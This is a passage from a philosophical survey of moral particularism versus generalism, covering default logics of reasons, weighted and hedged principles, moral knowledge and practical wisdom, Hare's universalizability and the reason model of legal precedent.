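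Later formal work has given reasons more structure. In *Beyond Reasons and Obligations*, Knoks and Streit apply Gert's distinction between a reason's requiring strength and its justifying strength to acts that go beyond duty. A single ordering of reasons handles such acts awkwardly. If a child is in a burning building and we leave the child's life and the burns you would suffer unranked, there are two stable scenarios, so you may go in or stay out. This is the correct result, but it doesn't show that going in is heroic while staying out is merely permissible.

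### Can one reason follow from another?

Suppose you have promised to lend a friend $5 and to give $5 to charity. You have only $15, and a movie costs $7, so it seems you ought not to see the movie. Horty thinks this "ought" needs no reason of its own, so we don't have to derive a reason not to see the movie from your two promises. On his account, the promises yield conclusions about lending and giving, which, combined with the facts about your money, entail that you won't see the movie.

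Nair and Horty show how easily principles for deriving reasons from other reasons, which some philosophers want, can go wrong. Two such principles look harmless: a reason to do something is also a reason to do whatever that act entails, and reasons to do two compatible things give you a reason to do both. Suppose you have promised Sam that you will meet him for a drink and promised Melissa that you won't.

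1. You have a reason to meet Sam.
2. So you have a reason to meet Sam or throw him into a canal.
3. You also have a reason not to meet Sam.
4. So you have a reason to do one of the two things in line 2 without meeting Sam.
5. So you have a reason to throw Sam into a canal.

Philosophers sometimes avoid similar results about "ought" by denying that obligations can conflict. Nobody can plausibly deny that reasons conflict, so we must reject at least one of the two principles.

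Bonevac (2018), in *Defaulting on Reasons*, criticizes Horty's approach. Bonevac, Nicholas Asher and Michael Morreau had developed an alternative, which treats a claim about reasons as a conditional statement that allows exceptions. In Horty's system, defaults are rules for drawing conclusions, not statements, so they can't be true or false or follow from one another. This avoids the argument about Sam, but the system can't always reason by cases. Suppose you remember promising to help either Emma or her sister move house on Saturday, but not which of them. Either promise would be a reason to keep Saturday free, so you should keep it free. But the facts entail neither that you promised Emma nor that you promised her sister, so neither default is triggered. We can add another default for this case, but a better logic would not need it. Some of the rival input/output logics that Parent describes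 do support this kind of reasoning.

### Weights and hedges

Ross's followers usually say principles have weights, while others say they have exceptions. Knoks builds a formal model of each view. In his main example, you have promised to have dinner with a friend but come across a child drowning in a pond. On the weighted model, the promise counts in favor of dinner, but the child's need outweighs it. On the hedged model, you ought to keep your promise unless a child is drowning.

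Knoks proves that we can translate any set of weighted principles into hedged ones. To each principle, we add an exception for every conflicting principle that is at least as strong. The same considerations then count as reasons, the same reasons defeat each other, and you ought to do the same things. We can translate hedged principles back into weighted ones if the hedges only settle conflicts between principles.

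Hedges can also cancel a reason entirely, which weights cannot do. If your friend got the promise by threatening you, only an opposing principle with more weight can defeat the promise in the weighted model, so the promise still counts for something. Knoks therefore adds a mixed model, in which principles have both weights and hedges, so that a threat can cancel the promise without being a reason to stay away from dinner.

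Dancy has argued that hedged principles cannot explain why an overridden reason still matters, for example by giving someone a reason to apologize. Knoks replies that this argument must fail if hedged and weighted principles are equivalent. His reply depends on how he defines a reason. In his hedged model, a promise to go to dinner is still a reason to go even when a drowning child makes the principle inapplicable. Many defenders of hedged principles would say that a principle gives no reason where it doesn't apply, so Dancy's objection still applies to their view.

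Maya's original case also tests the equivalence. Her brother's drunkenness may only outweigh her promise, or it may also cancel it. The mixed model can distinguish these possibilities, but the hedged model represents both with the same principle, "lend the car if you promised, unless he is drunk". Knoks acknowledges that the mixed model would have an advantage if there were clear cases in which one fact both outweighs and cancels a reason. Maya's case is a plausible example, though people who think her promise still counts will disagree.

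### Holism from general rules

Horty uses his logic to answer Dancy's argument from holism. In the drug example, the red appearance is a reason to believe one thing in one case and the opposite in another, but the same three rules apply in both. Reasons can therefore vary as holists say even though a fixed set of general rules governs them. McKeever and Ridge had already made this point using principles that list their own exceptions. Horty adds a system in which no default has to list its exceptions, because other defaults can supply them.

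Parent supports this conclusion with Dancy's example of the borrowed book. One default is to return a borrowed book to the person who lent it, and a stronger one is to return a stolen book to the library. If the friend who lent you the book stole it from the library, you should return it to the library. But in this version, the stronger default only overrides the first. Dancy thinks that borrowing a stolen book gives you no reason at all to return it to the thief, so we need to add that the theft excludes the first default.

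Parent claims to have found a second source of holism in duties that arise when people fail in other duties. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, you ought to go and help your neighbors. If you go, you ought to tell them you're coming, and if you don't go, you ought not to tell them. This is weaker support for holism because, in Parent's formal version, the reason to tell them is that you are going. When you don't go, that feature is absent, so it hasn't changed its valence.

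Schroeder uses Horty's work to support his suggestion that generalists could retreat one level further than Ross. He calls the resulting view *default generalism*: "No feature is a default unless some feature is intrinsically a default." Promising might then be a default in every possible case, though something such as coercion could stop it from being a reason. Some defaults would stay the same across cases even if every reason varied.

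Such defaults are harder to detect than Ross's duties. An outweighed duty leaves signs, such as a reason to apologize, but a default that coercion has removed leaves none. Someone who says that a coerced promise is still a default in favor of keeping it seems to agree with Dancy about everything that happens in that case. The evidence for the default must come from elsewhere, perhaps from how it explains why other promises count and why coercion matters.

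A particularist can also reply that there may be infinitely many rules. Horty's definitions don't require *D* to be finite. If morality were completely irregular, we could still write one default for each possible situation, with a full description as its premise and the correct verdict as its conclusion. The logic would then give the right answer every time, but the rules would be only the trivial list that supervenience guarantees. Holton's principled particularism also fits the system, because a few defaults could yield each verdict even if no finite list yielded them all. So we can't infer from a default model of moral reasons that there are few enough rules to state. Horty still shows that holism doesn't entail particularism, because that takes only one holistic example with a short list of rules, which he provides.

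A model of reasoning also doesn't explain morality. Nair and Horty say that a logic of reasons need not settle what reasons are or which ones exist, just as ordinary logic need not settle which statements are true. The definitions of "triggered" and "defeated" are general, and all the moral content is in the defaults. A particularist can regard "keep your promises" as a useful summary of many cases in which promises counted, and Horty's logic would work equally well. Default generalism requires the further claim that promises count in particular cases *because* promising is a default. The model is more directly relevant to Dancy's claim that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. It shows in detail how people could think with principles, but not that they have to.

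Finally, someone must choose the defaults and their priorities. We ranked Rescue above Meet because we already knew that you should rescue Max. Knoks stresses that such a ranking is specific to a particular case, and that in many other cases promises take precedence over helping. If people supply a new ranking each time, their judgment largely determines the conclusion. Horty's defaults about priorities answer part of this objection, because a general rule could rank a need higher when a life is at stake. But such rules can conflict too, and we then need either further rules to rank them or a judgment that no rule supplies.

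Even with the rules and priorities fixed, we still have to choose a logic. Parent imagines an employee who ought to visit London, Paris and Amsterdam, in that order of importance, but can't visit both London and Paris. On Parent's preferred way of comparing sets of obligations, the employee ought to visit London and Amsterdam. A second method ranks one set at least as high as another only if every obligation in the first set is at least as strong as every obligation in the other. This leaves the two possible pairs of trips unranked, so the employee could do his duty by visiting Paris and Amsterdam. Parent rejects the second method because it gives the wrong answer, so he is using a judgment about a case to choose the logic.

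Generalists can reply that every theory needs starting points, and that choosing a rule in one case commits us in others. If we rank Rescue above Meet because a life is at stake, we have to do the same when the person in the canal is a stranger, unless another rule makes an exception. This constrains people who decide on their rules in advance, but not people who add a new exclusion whenever the rules give an unwelcome verdict, because their rules only record judgments they have already made.

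## Whether moral knowledge requires principles

Some generalists argue that moral thought does depend on principles, because otherwise people couldn't know what they plainly know about right and wrong.

Nearly all particularists and generalists agree that people sometimes know that a particular act is wrong, as Maya knows that she shouldn't hand her keys to a drunk man. People can also judge unfamiliar situations, and some are better at this than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism sets aside moral knowledge that depends on other moral knowledge, such as knowing that a treaty is unjust because a reliable friend said so. The dispute is about where moral knowledge comes from in the first place.

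### Learning a pattern from examples

A child learns the word "right" by hearing people apply it to a limited number of acts, and then applies it to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that this would be impossible unless right acts had something in common. They also stress how much our moral judgments depend on descriptive information. Suppose we learn that an act broke a promise, and judge it wrong. We then learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decide that the act was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgment.

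Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn "right" from finitely many examples and go on to apply it correctly to new acts.
2. They can do this only if the new acts share a pattern with the examples.
3. People recognize right acts by their descriptive features.
4. So right acts share a descriptive pattern.
5. A moral principle can state this pattern.

Without a pattern, a child learning "right" would be like someone who sees ten numbers drawn at random and has to continue the series.

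Supervenience does not supply the pattern. It guarantees only a truth of this form, in which each *D* is a complete description of an act and the world around it:

An act is right if and only if it is *D*<sub>1</sub> or *D*<sub>2</sub> or *D*<sub>3</sub> or …

Neither side calls this list a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and, as Leibowitz (2014) points out in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, doesn't explain why any act is right. Nor could anyone learn the list from examples, because knowing the first thousand items wouldn't help them predict the next.

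Particularists can accept steps 1 and 2 but say that the pattern is a moral one. Kind acts resemble one another in being kind, and a child can learn to recognize this resemblance even if nobody can describe it in non-moral terms. Similarly, someone who knows Haydn's music well may recognize his style in a quartet new to them without being able to define the style in terms of notes and rhythms. On this view, moral concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the acts they apply to share no natural feature.

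Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that shapelessness violates the platitude that a word applies to things because of how those things are. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers a limited defense of shapelessness against this objection. The platitude seems too weak to refute shapelessness, because each kind act could be kind because of its features even if quite different features make other acts kind.

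Shapelessness is also hard to establish. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, particularists might mean only that no descriptive pattern is part of the meaning of "kind". But then someone who knew which acts were kind could still discover a pattern among them, as chemists discovered what samples of gold have in common. To rule this out, particularists must claim there is no pattern to discover, and reflecting on the concept of kindness can't show that.

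Generalists can add that a child's brain is finite and receives only physical signals, such as sights and sounds, so some finite procedure must lead from those signals to her judgment that an act is kind. That seems right, but the procedure might be far too complicated to count as a principle. It would also reproduce her mistakes, and it would explain why she *calls* acts kind, not why they are kind. The argument from learning therefore makes it likely that people use moral words with some regularity, which falls well short of a standard of right and wrong.

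McKeever and Ridge reject the argument too, although they are generalists. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they doubt that analyzing moral concepts can settle the dispute, and they see considerable force in Moore's "open question" argument. Whatever descriptive account of rightness someone proposes, a person who understands the word "right" can still sensibly ask whether acts that fit it are right. McKeever and Ridge therefore argue from what people know rather than from what moral words mean.

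### The argument from practical wisdom

McKeever and Ridge's argument in *Principled Ethics* has two stages, the first of which concerns how little information people need to reach moral conclusions. Suppose Maya is planning a picnic and knows that it would be pleasant, which is a reason to hold it. She knows only a few facts about the picnic, and countless others could have stopped the pleasure from being a reason. McKeever and Ridge argue that she couldn't justifiably reach a moral conclusion from so little information unless some hedged principle, which they call a default principle, were true. One of their examples, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is roughly that if an action would be pleasant, and nothing else in the situation explains why this is not a reason to do it, then it is a reason to do it.

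The second stage removes the hedge. It concerns practical wisdom, the ability to acquire moral knowledge reliably in a wide range of situations. McKeever and Ridge imagine a practically wise person, Wanda, who visits an entirely alien culture. They think that if she learns all the non-moral facts about it, she should be able to tell which of its practices are wrong. But if endlessly many kinds of fact could be reasons or defeat them, she might always be missing one. So McKeever and Ridge conclude that there are finitely many kinds and that Wanda already knows them. She can then replace "nothing else explains why not" with a list of everything that could. In a passage that Leibowitz quotes, they say that practical wisdom involves having internalized "a finite and manageable set of non-hedged moral principles", which together cover all of morality.

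Leibowitz calls this the checklist model. On his reconstruction, a wise person judging whether Maya should lend her car would:

1. go through every possible moral reason and find those present, such as a promise or a danger;
2. go through the possible enablers and disablers, such as threats, to see which of these reasons count;
3. go through the possible intensifiers and attenuators to see how much they count;
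4. find the exceptionless principle that determines how reasons of these weights balance, and deduce the verdict.

McKeever and Ridge do not claim that people must know principles before they can know anything about particular cases. Schroeder takes their reluctance to defend this stronger view as a sign that particularist claims about moral knowledge are more plausible than particularist claims about what makes acts right.

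### Swans and motorcycles

Schroeder compares the first stage with induction. Someone who has seen a hundred swans, all white, may reasonably conclude that all swans are white. It is doubtful that this generalization from limited evidence depends on a true hedged principle such as "if you have seen a hundred white swans, then, other things equal, all swans are white". Schroeder asks why moral conclusions should be any different.

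A generalist could answer that induction leads to knowledge only where nature is regular. If the color of swans changed unpredictably from lake to lake, seeing a hundred white swans would not help us predict the color of swans on the next lake. Moral knowledge may likewise require that reasons behave fairly regularly. But a swan-watcher doesn't have to know any law about color, and the regularity only has to cover the swans she judges. Generalists need regularity across all possible cases, and knowledge of a limited range of cases is poor evidence for that.

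Schroeder also finds the second stage hard to reconcile with what McKeever and Ridge say about evidence. They accept that there is no short list of what can be evidence or defeat it, yet people know a great deal about swans, trains and the weather. If that knowledge doesn't require a short list, moral knowledge may not require a short list of moral reasons either.

He also doubts that particularists have to believe in anyone as wise as Wanda. To avoid moral skepticism, they need only grant that people know some moral truths, not that anyone could judge correctly in completely new circumstances. Schroeder thinks McKeever and Ridge do better when they appeal to fiction, since readers seem able to judge characters in worlds very unlike their own. However, novelists usually write about greed, loyalty and fear, so most invented worlds are morally familiar even when they differ from ours in other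 ways.

Leibowitz thinks practical wisdom may be a skill, and skills have limits. An experienced off-road motorcyclist can ride over ground slightly different from what she learned on, and she will probably adapt to strange terrain faster than a beginner, but we don't expect her to ride well everywhere. He imagines Wendy, whose judgment is as reliable as Wanda's in familiar and fairly familiar surroundings but who can't form any moral judgments in radically alien ones. It would be odd to deny that Wendy is wise, and if she is, wisdom doesn't require a complete list.

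It is also not obvious that Wanda could work out which acts were wrong even if she knew all the non-moral facts. Leibowitz supposes that she has a supercomputer that can tell her the location and properties of every particle in the alien world. The ability to tell from this information which acts were wrong would be extraordinary, but it would hardly resemble what we normally call practical wisdom.

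His most damaging objection is that if moral knowledge came only from a complete checklist, people with an incomplete one would have no moral knowledge of their own, and it is hard to see how a child could gradually acquire any. If ordinary people gain moral knowledge in some other way, wise people may just be better at it. A checklist also seems unnecessary for judging danger, since people can tell that an act is dangerous without knowing in advance every kind of fact that could make an act dangerous or safe.

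Generalists can reply that Wanda's grasp of the principles is only implicit. We credit people with grasping *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "if *A* then *B*" and "*A*" to "*B*", because they reason well, even though they never use the rule as a premise. But McKeever and Ridge say the wise person "can articulate" all the potential reasons and defeaters, a much stronger claim. An implicit grasp also looks much like the skill Leibowitz describes.

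According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Thomas objects that the argument demands too much of a knower, because it seems to assume that people must be able to rule out every possible defeater. If Maya's brother is sober and asks for the car she promised him, she can know that she ought to lend it without first establishing that he isn't planning a robbery. Her knowledge depends on there being no such plan, but she needs to check only if something makes her suspicious. In *Another Particularism*, Thomas (2011) bases a case for particularism on the fact that further information can always defeat a moral conclusion. He argues that people may rely on a judgment until they meet a specific reason to doubt it, so they don't need principles to cope with the overwhelming amount of information that might matter.

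This explains how Maya can know something on one occasion, but not why people who reason this way are so often right. They would keep making mistakes if defeaters that nobody thinks to check for were common, so such defeaters must be fairly rare. But they need to be rare only in the situations people actually face, and Wendy's wisdom requires no more than that.

### Seeing what to do

Some particularists compare moral knowledge with perception. McDowell describes a kind person as someone with a reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires. Such a person "sees situations in a certain distinctive way" as a result of her upbringing and experience, rather than applying a universal principle. McNaughton similarly asks for close attention to each case. Dancy warns against "looking away", as when someone makes a plainly unjust decision so that it fits one he made before.

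This doesn't have to mean that we see moral properties the way we see colors. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, gives the example of seeing that a little girl is shy. Only someone who has the concept of shyness can see this, and acquiring the concept takes experience of other people.

Comparing moral knowledge to perception does not itself support particularism, because people can also "see" things that depend on rules. A fluent speaker sees at once that a sentence is ungrammatical. McKeever and Ridge argue that even expert chess players, who seem simply to see the best move, follow sophisticated rules. Robert Audi defends a perceptual account of moral knowledge without being a particularist. At most, the comparison puts some pressure on generalists to explain why principles matter so much if the best judges never consult them.

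Perception also requires something to perceive. Maya has to know that handing over the keys would be wrong before she does it, when there is no act to see, and people can also judge hypothetical acts that will never happen. Nor can an act simply be wrong, in the way that a patch of paint can simply look red. It must be wrong because of something else about it. Maya can see that her brother is drunk, but seeing this is different from knowing that his drunkenness makes it wrong to give him the keys. A theory of moral knowledge most needs to explain how she knows this connection.

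Onora O'Neill worries instead that if principles have no role, people can rely only on "mere, sheer perception" and will have no way to settle disagreements. Smith connects this with what Wilfrid Sellars called the Myth of the Given, the idea that an experience could justify a belief without drawing on anything the person already knows. A particularist who told Maya to consider only the present case would be relying on something similar, because Maya could not use what she had learned from other cases. Smith thinks this is a caricature of particularism, because someone can use what an old case taught them without forcing a new case to fit the old decision.

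### Knowing how to use "and"

Dancy once described what a virtuous person brings to a new situation as a "contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters". This is hardly an explanation, and McKeever and Ridge think such an ability would be much less reliable than one guided by principles. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that their own account may need a similar ability, because they want people to revise their principles when new considerations arise. To decide when to revise them, people must use either further principles, which raises the same question again, or judgment that no principle guides.

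Dancy compares moral competence with knowing how to use the word "and". Logic books define "and" as joining two statements that are both true, but English speakers also understand "two and two make four", "Maya and her brother lifted the piano" and "one more word and I'm leaving". They know the range of contributions "and" can make to a sentence and can recognize which one it makes in a sentence they have never heard. Few could state a rule that covers all these uses. Dancy thinks that someone who understands cruelty or promising similarly knows the kinds of difference it can make to what one ought to do.

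The comparison shows how knowledge could be general without being a principle about what always happens. But "and" may have only a dozen or so uses, and linguists try to state rules for each of them. If promises also matter in only a dozen or so ways, a generalist can try to list them. Speakers can also quickly tell whether they have used a word correctly by whether other people understand them. There is no equally simple way to check whether someone has correctly judged that a promise gives no reason to keep it.

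Followers of Wittgenstein go further and argue that no set of rules can fully capture competence with *any* concept. If so, the particularist's position would be less mysterious but also less distinctive, because it would be as true of the concepts of a chair and a triangle as of moral concepts. Traditional moral theorists might not be troubled by this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Kantians could "sleep easily" if the categorical imperative turned out to have the same status as *modus ponens*.

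### Moral knowledge without observation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* describes a familiar view on which people know a fundamental moral principle *a priori*, in a way that doesn't rest on observation, and combine it with facts they have observed. For example, Maya already knows a principle about endangering people, observes that her brother is drunk, and infers that she should keep the keys.

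Particularists can't accept this account, because it needs a principle. They also struggle to claim that moral knowledge rests entirely on observation, since observation doesn't seem to reveal that danger counts against an act. Dancy therefore holds that the basic moral facts are facts about what is a reason for what in a particular case, and that people know them *a priori*. But given holism, these facts are contingent: they could have been otherwise. Maya has a reason to tell a joke because it would please her brother, but his pleasure might not have been a reason if the joke had been cruel. So Dancy has to accept that people know some contingent facts *a priori*.

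This is unusual but not absurd. "I am here now" is contingent, since I could have been somewhere else, yet I can know it without looking around. McKeever and Ridge allow that there may be some knowledge of this kind, but deny that moral knowledge is an example. The comparison supports them, because I know that I am here now from how the words in that sentence work, and nothing comparable guarantees that pleasure is a reason in the case in front of me. Leibowitz, who defends particularism, also finds their criticism compelling.

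In his reply, *Are basic moral facts both contingent and a priori?*, Dancy (2008) returns to the question of whether these facts are contingent. There is room for doubt, because although pleasure is not always a reason, by supervenience it must be a reason in any situation exactly like this one. If the moral fact is about pleasure in *exactly these circumstances*, it could not have been otherwise. But then it concerns an enormous number of details, most of which Maya doesn't know. If it concerns only the details she has noticed, it may have exceptions.

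Leibowitz suggests that people may have *a priori* knowledge of generalizations with exceptions, such as "keeping a promise is normally right-making". We can't deduce a verdict from such a generalization, but it could still help explain a judgment. He also points to the necessary connections that supervenience guarantees, which particularists accept. Nobody can use those connections to decide what to do, but generalists have not produced exceptionless principles that people know and can use either. He therefore thinks the two sides are in the same position.

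For everyday purposes, he adds, we have simpler explanations. If someone asks how Jane knows that an act is right, we might say that she knows it is compassionate, that she has been in this situation before or that a reliable friend told her. None of these guarantees that she is right, but we give the same kinds of explanation for how John knows that Jim is upset. They explain well how Jane differs from someone who doesn't know, but they don't explain why compassion should be a sign of rightness, which is what both sides were trying to explain.

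### Learning from one case for another

Some opponents of particularism object that it can't explain moral education. Nate Jackson (2016) agrees that this would be a serious objection, and notes that Dancy says almost nothing about how people acquire the sensitivities he recommends. Smith (2011), in *Perception and the myth of the moral given*, raises a related problem for anyone who thinks that principles cannot express moral knowledge. If people can't put their moral knowledge into words, it is hard to see how they could pass it on to their children.

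David Bakhurst answers on behalf of particularists. He starts from what parents hope their children will become and argues that these hopes are consistent with particularism. Parents want a child who notices when someone is hurt, cares about it and thinks again when she has made a mistake, not just one who obeys a list of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bakhurst thinks particularists should pay more attention to this kind of development and less to metaphysics.

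On such an account, a child learns from one case what a consideration *can* do in another. A boy who lies to his sister about a broken toy, and sees how betrayed she feels, learns something about lying without learning that every lie is wrong. Parents may still say "don't lie", since Dancy allows that a principle can remind people of the sort of importance a feature can have. He treats imaginary cases similarly. A story can show a child how a promise might matter, but not that it must matter in the same way in her own life. Nate Jackson, in *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases*, thinks this explains too little about how people learn, and uses John Dewey's work on imagination to strengthen it.

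Generalists say that the child still needs some way to tell which cases are alike. Telling the truth can also hurt people, so a child who learns only that lying *can* matter hasn't learned what distinguishes it from honesty. The child also has to expect that the fact that something is a lie will probably count against it next time, and this expectation is reasonable only if lies have something in common. Bakhurst can agree that children form such expectations, and that these expectations are usually right in the kind of life the children lead. A child who learns "don't lie" as a rule also needs more than the rule, because nobody can list in advance all the games, jokes and surprise parties to which it doesn't apply.

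## Treating like cases alike without principles

Parents who teach a boy that it was wrong to lie to his sister expect him to see that the same lie to his brother would be wrong too. If he didn't, they would think he hadn't understood. Generalists often take this demand for consistency as a sign that moral thinking needs principles, because following a principle is an obvious way to treat like cases alike.

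### What Hare required

Hare thought that the demand to treat like cases alike comes from the meaning of words such as "ought". According to Lemasters in *Hare on Universalizability*, Hare held that a moral judgment commits the speaker to a similar judgment about anything exactly like its subject, or "like it in the relevant respects". In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) presents universalizability as a logical thesis from which nothing substantially moral follows. People can use it to see that two of their judgments conflict, but not to decide which one to give up.

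In Hare's main example, with names added, Ann owes Ben money, Ben owes Carl money, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If Ben says that he ought to send Ann to prison, he has to accept that Carl ought to do the same to him. Hare also thought that moral judgments are prescriptive, so Ben can't sincerely say that Carl ought to do this unless he is willing for it to happen. If he isn't, he must withdraw his judgment about Ann. Ben can avoid withdrawing it by finding a relevant difference between the two debts, but "this time the debtor is me" doesn't count, because the difference must be one that could apply to anybody. He can also accept that he and Ann should both go to prison, which Hare thought only a "fanatic" would do.

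A principle can have twenty exceptions and still be universal in R. M. Hare's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that "always give true evidence on oath" is more specific than "always tell the truth", but both are universal because neither mentions a particular person.

On a weak reading, universalizability concerns only cases that are exactly alike apart from which individuals are involved. Particularists accept this, since it follows from supervenience. On a strong reading, universalizability amounts to atomism. Dancy read Hare this way, but McNaughton and Rawling are among those who disagree. Hare's later book *Moral Thinking* supports them. In a passage that Gale quotes in *Hare's Error*, Hare says that moral judgments are universalizable "in only one sense", namely that they entail identical judgments about cases with identical universal properties.

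The weak reading requires very little. Gale points out that we wouldn't even have to give everyone's interests equal weight. We could count car owners' interests twice as much as cyclists', as long as we did so in every relevantly similar case. Don Locke, one of the critics Lemasters discusses, complained that Hare's thesis seems to reduce to the triviality that cases are alike unless they are different.

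Alasdair MacIntyre thought even this much was too strong. He used Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. MacIntyre thought the student could decide that he ought to go without condemning someone in the same position who stayed. Locke replied that the student might think the other person's choice wrong but not blame him for it. Both choices may also have been permissible, in which case the student had to make up his mind but would have been mistaken to say that he *ought* to go. Neither reply requires giving up the weak reading.

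### Choosing chocolates

Critics of particularism want more than the weak reading. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy considers the objection that particularists can't distinguish moral choices from choosing chocolates. Someone who picks a rum truffle today and a peppermint cream tomorrow has nothing to explain. The critics say moral choices differ because we must make similar ones in similar circumstances, and that particularists have abandoned this requirement.

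Dancy answers that moral choices differ from whims because there are moral reasons for and against them, and normally nothing like these reasons applies to choosing a chocolate. This seems right. Someone who faced only one moral choice in her life could still get it wrong, even though she would have no earlier choice to be consistent with.

Dancy gives a similar answer to the charge that particularists are inconsistent if they count a feature as a reason in one case and not in another. Beliefs are consistent if they can all be true together, and he sees no grounds for requiring more of moral judgments. If holism is true, "the promise counts here" and "the promise doesn't count there" can both be true, so it is consistent to believe both. Anyone who insists that they conflict is assuming that holism is false.

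That defends particularists against the charge of inconsistency, but joint truth is an easy test to pass. Suppose someone decides by tossing a coin whether each lie she hears about is wrong. No two of the lies are exactly alike, so some relevant difference might separate the ones she condemns from the ones she excuses, and her judgments might all be true. Dancy can say that she is at fault because she has no reason for any of them. But then consistency doesn't help us find the fault, and we would have to examine the lies one by one. An atomist, by contrast, knows at once that she has made a mistake if she says that breaking a promise counted against one act but not against another.

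### Three demands

Dancy says everyone agrees that different judgments about two cases can both be correct only if the cases differ in some relevant way. The disagreement is about what else we can ask of the person making the judgments.

Suppose two friends ask Maya whether their wedding speeches are any good. Both speeches are dull, but Leo gave his yesterday and Nina will give hers tomorrow. Maya thinks it would be fine to tell Leo that his was lovely but wrong to tell Nina the same.

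| Demand | How Maya could meet it |
|---|---|
| A relevant difference exists. | There is one, whether or not she has any idea what it is. |
| She can name the difference. | "Nina can still improve her speech." |
| She can state a principle that covers it. | "You may tell a kind lie about someone's work only if it is too late to improve it." |

If a relevant difference only has to exist, Maya only has to be right that there is one. People sometimes notice a difference before they can describe it, so she is not necessarily wrong when she cannot say what it is. But an employer who turns down one of two equally qualified applicants because "something felt different" may be responding to the applicant's accent. Asking him to name the difference gives him and everyone else a chance to find out whether he is.

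Demanding a principle can be too strict. Suppose Leo wants Maya's opinion before he quits his job to become a professional speaker. It is too late to improve yesterday's speech, but the lie could now do him serious harm. Maya could add "and nothing important depends on your opinion" to her principle, but someone could then look for a counterexample to the new version. Her original judgments about Leo and Nina seem just as reasonable even though she can't finish this process. A hedged principle, such as "honesty usually matters more when people can still act on it", is much easier to supply, and many particularists would accept it as a useful reminder.

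Dancy suggests that a generalist might demand a principle, while a particularist might ask only for some reason to judge the cases differently. Hare's own demand doesn't clearly match either of these. He said that someone who judges apparently similar cases differently must either produce a principle that distinguishes them "or admit the existence of" one. Hare's principles can be as specific as we like, so any relevant difference can be included in some universal principle. Admitting that such a principle exists therefore adds little to admitting that there is a relevant difference.

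Asking Maya to name the difference seems the most reasonable of the three as a general rule, but if particularists are right, what she says about one case never limits what she can say about the next. She can say that it matters for Nina that the speech isn't finished, and next week treat the same fact as irrelevant to somebody else. She would then have to name a further difference, but she will always be able to find one.

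### The reason model of precedent

Courts have a similar problem. They must follow earlier decisions, but new cases are never quite like old ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, theorists disagree about whether arguments from precedent have rational force and, if they do, why. One traditional answer is that each decision lays down a rule. In 2005 the legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed instead that the earlier court's assessment of the reasons in the case binds later courts. Horty, whose default logic also ranks reasons, turned this idea into a formal "reason model" in 2011.

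*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes a precedent in this model as having three parts: a set of factors that each favor one of the two sides, an outcome, and a reason. The reason consists of one or more factors favoring the winning side that the judge considered enough to defeat all the factors favoring the losing side.

Each decision therefore ranks some reasons above others. Let *X* be the judge's reason and *Y* the set of all opposing factors in the case. Then for any sets of factors *A* and *B* on the two sides:

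*A* outranks *B* if *A* includes all of *X*, and *B* includes nothing outside *Y*.

A new decision is acceptable only if it doesn't reverse a ranking that earlier decisions have established.

Suppose Maya treats her own decisions about lending her car as precedents. Everyone who asks for it is sober.

| Borrower | For lending | Against lending | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | She promised; he recently did her a favor | He returned it late last time; she wants it herself | Lend, because she promised |
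| Her neighbor | It would save him a long bus ride | He returned it late last time | Refuse, because he was late |
| Her colleague | She promised; it would save him a long bus ride | He returned it late last time | ? |

Her earlier decisions settle the new case:

1. By lending to her brother, Maya ranked a promise above a late return.
2. By refusing her neighbor, she ranked a late return above saving someone a bus ride.
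3. If she refused her colleague, her reason would have to be the late return, since nothing else counts against lending.
4. She would then be ranking the late return above the promise and the bus ride together, and so above the promise alone.
5. This contradicts step 1, so she has to lend him the car.
6. Her reason has to include the promise, because giving only the bus ride as her reason would contradict step 2.

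It matters that Maya gave the promise alone as her reason for lending to her brother. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) compares the reason model with a more cautious "result model", in which a precedent settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the same side. Under the result model, Maya could refuse her colleague, because he hasn't done her a favor and his case is therefore weaker than her brother's in one respect.

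The reason model still leaves Maya a lot of freedom. If her colleague arrives drunk, she can refuse him for that reason, because no earlier decision has ranked drunkenness against a promise. But by refusing, she ranks drunkenness above a promise, and she will have to respect that ranking next time. She can't justify a different decision merely by naming a difference between the cases, because letting that difference change the outcome must be consistent with her earlier decisions. She doesn't need a complete principle, though, since she doesn't have to say in advance what else could defeat a promise.

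We can also describe the same constraint in terms of rules. Raz set out a view on which a court may modify an earlier rule only by adding a restriction, and the new rule must still support the outcomes of the earlier cases that relied on the old one. Maya's first decision gives the rule "if I promised, lend the car", and her drunk colleague leads her to add "if the borrower is sober". In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty proves that this model of precedent is equivalent to one based on a shared ranking of reasons, but argues that we should think of courts as building up the ranking instead of making and modifying rules. A particularist can welcome this description, but a generalist can point to the equivalence and say that Maya has been making principles all along. Hare argued similarly in 1950 that many decisions establish a principle without deriving from one.

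Judges often have to follow a precedent they think was wrong, because the law gives earlier decisions authority. Maya's earlier decisions have no such authority over her. If she now thinks that she should have refused her brother, she can refuse her colleague. Even courts can sometimes avoid following bad precedents. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) notes that the decisions in real legal systems may not be consistent, and adds the dates of cases and the hierarchy of courts to a model of precedent. A decision then stops being binding if a later court has overruled it, or if it was made in ignorance of binding authority. In moral thought, the reason model is therefore best seen as a test of whether a person's judgments are consistent. If they are not, the person has to decide which one to abandon, as with Hare's logic.

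### Factors that stay on one side

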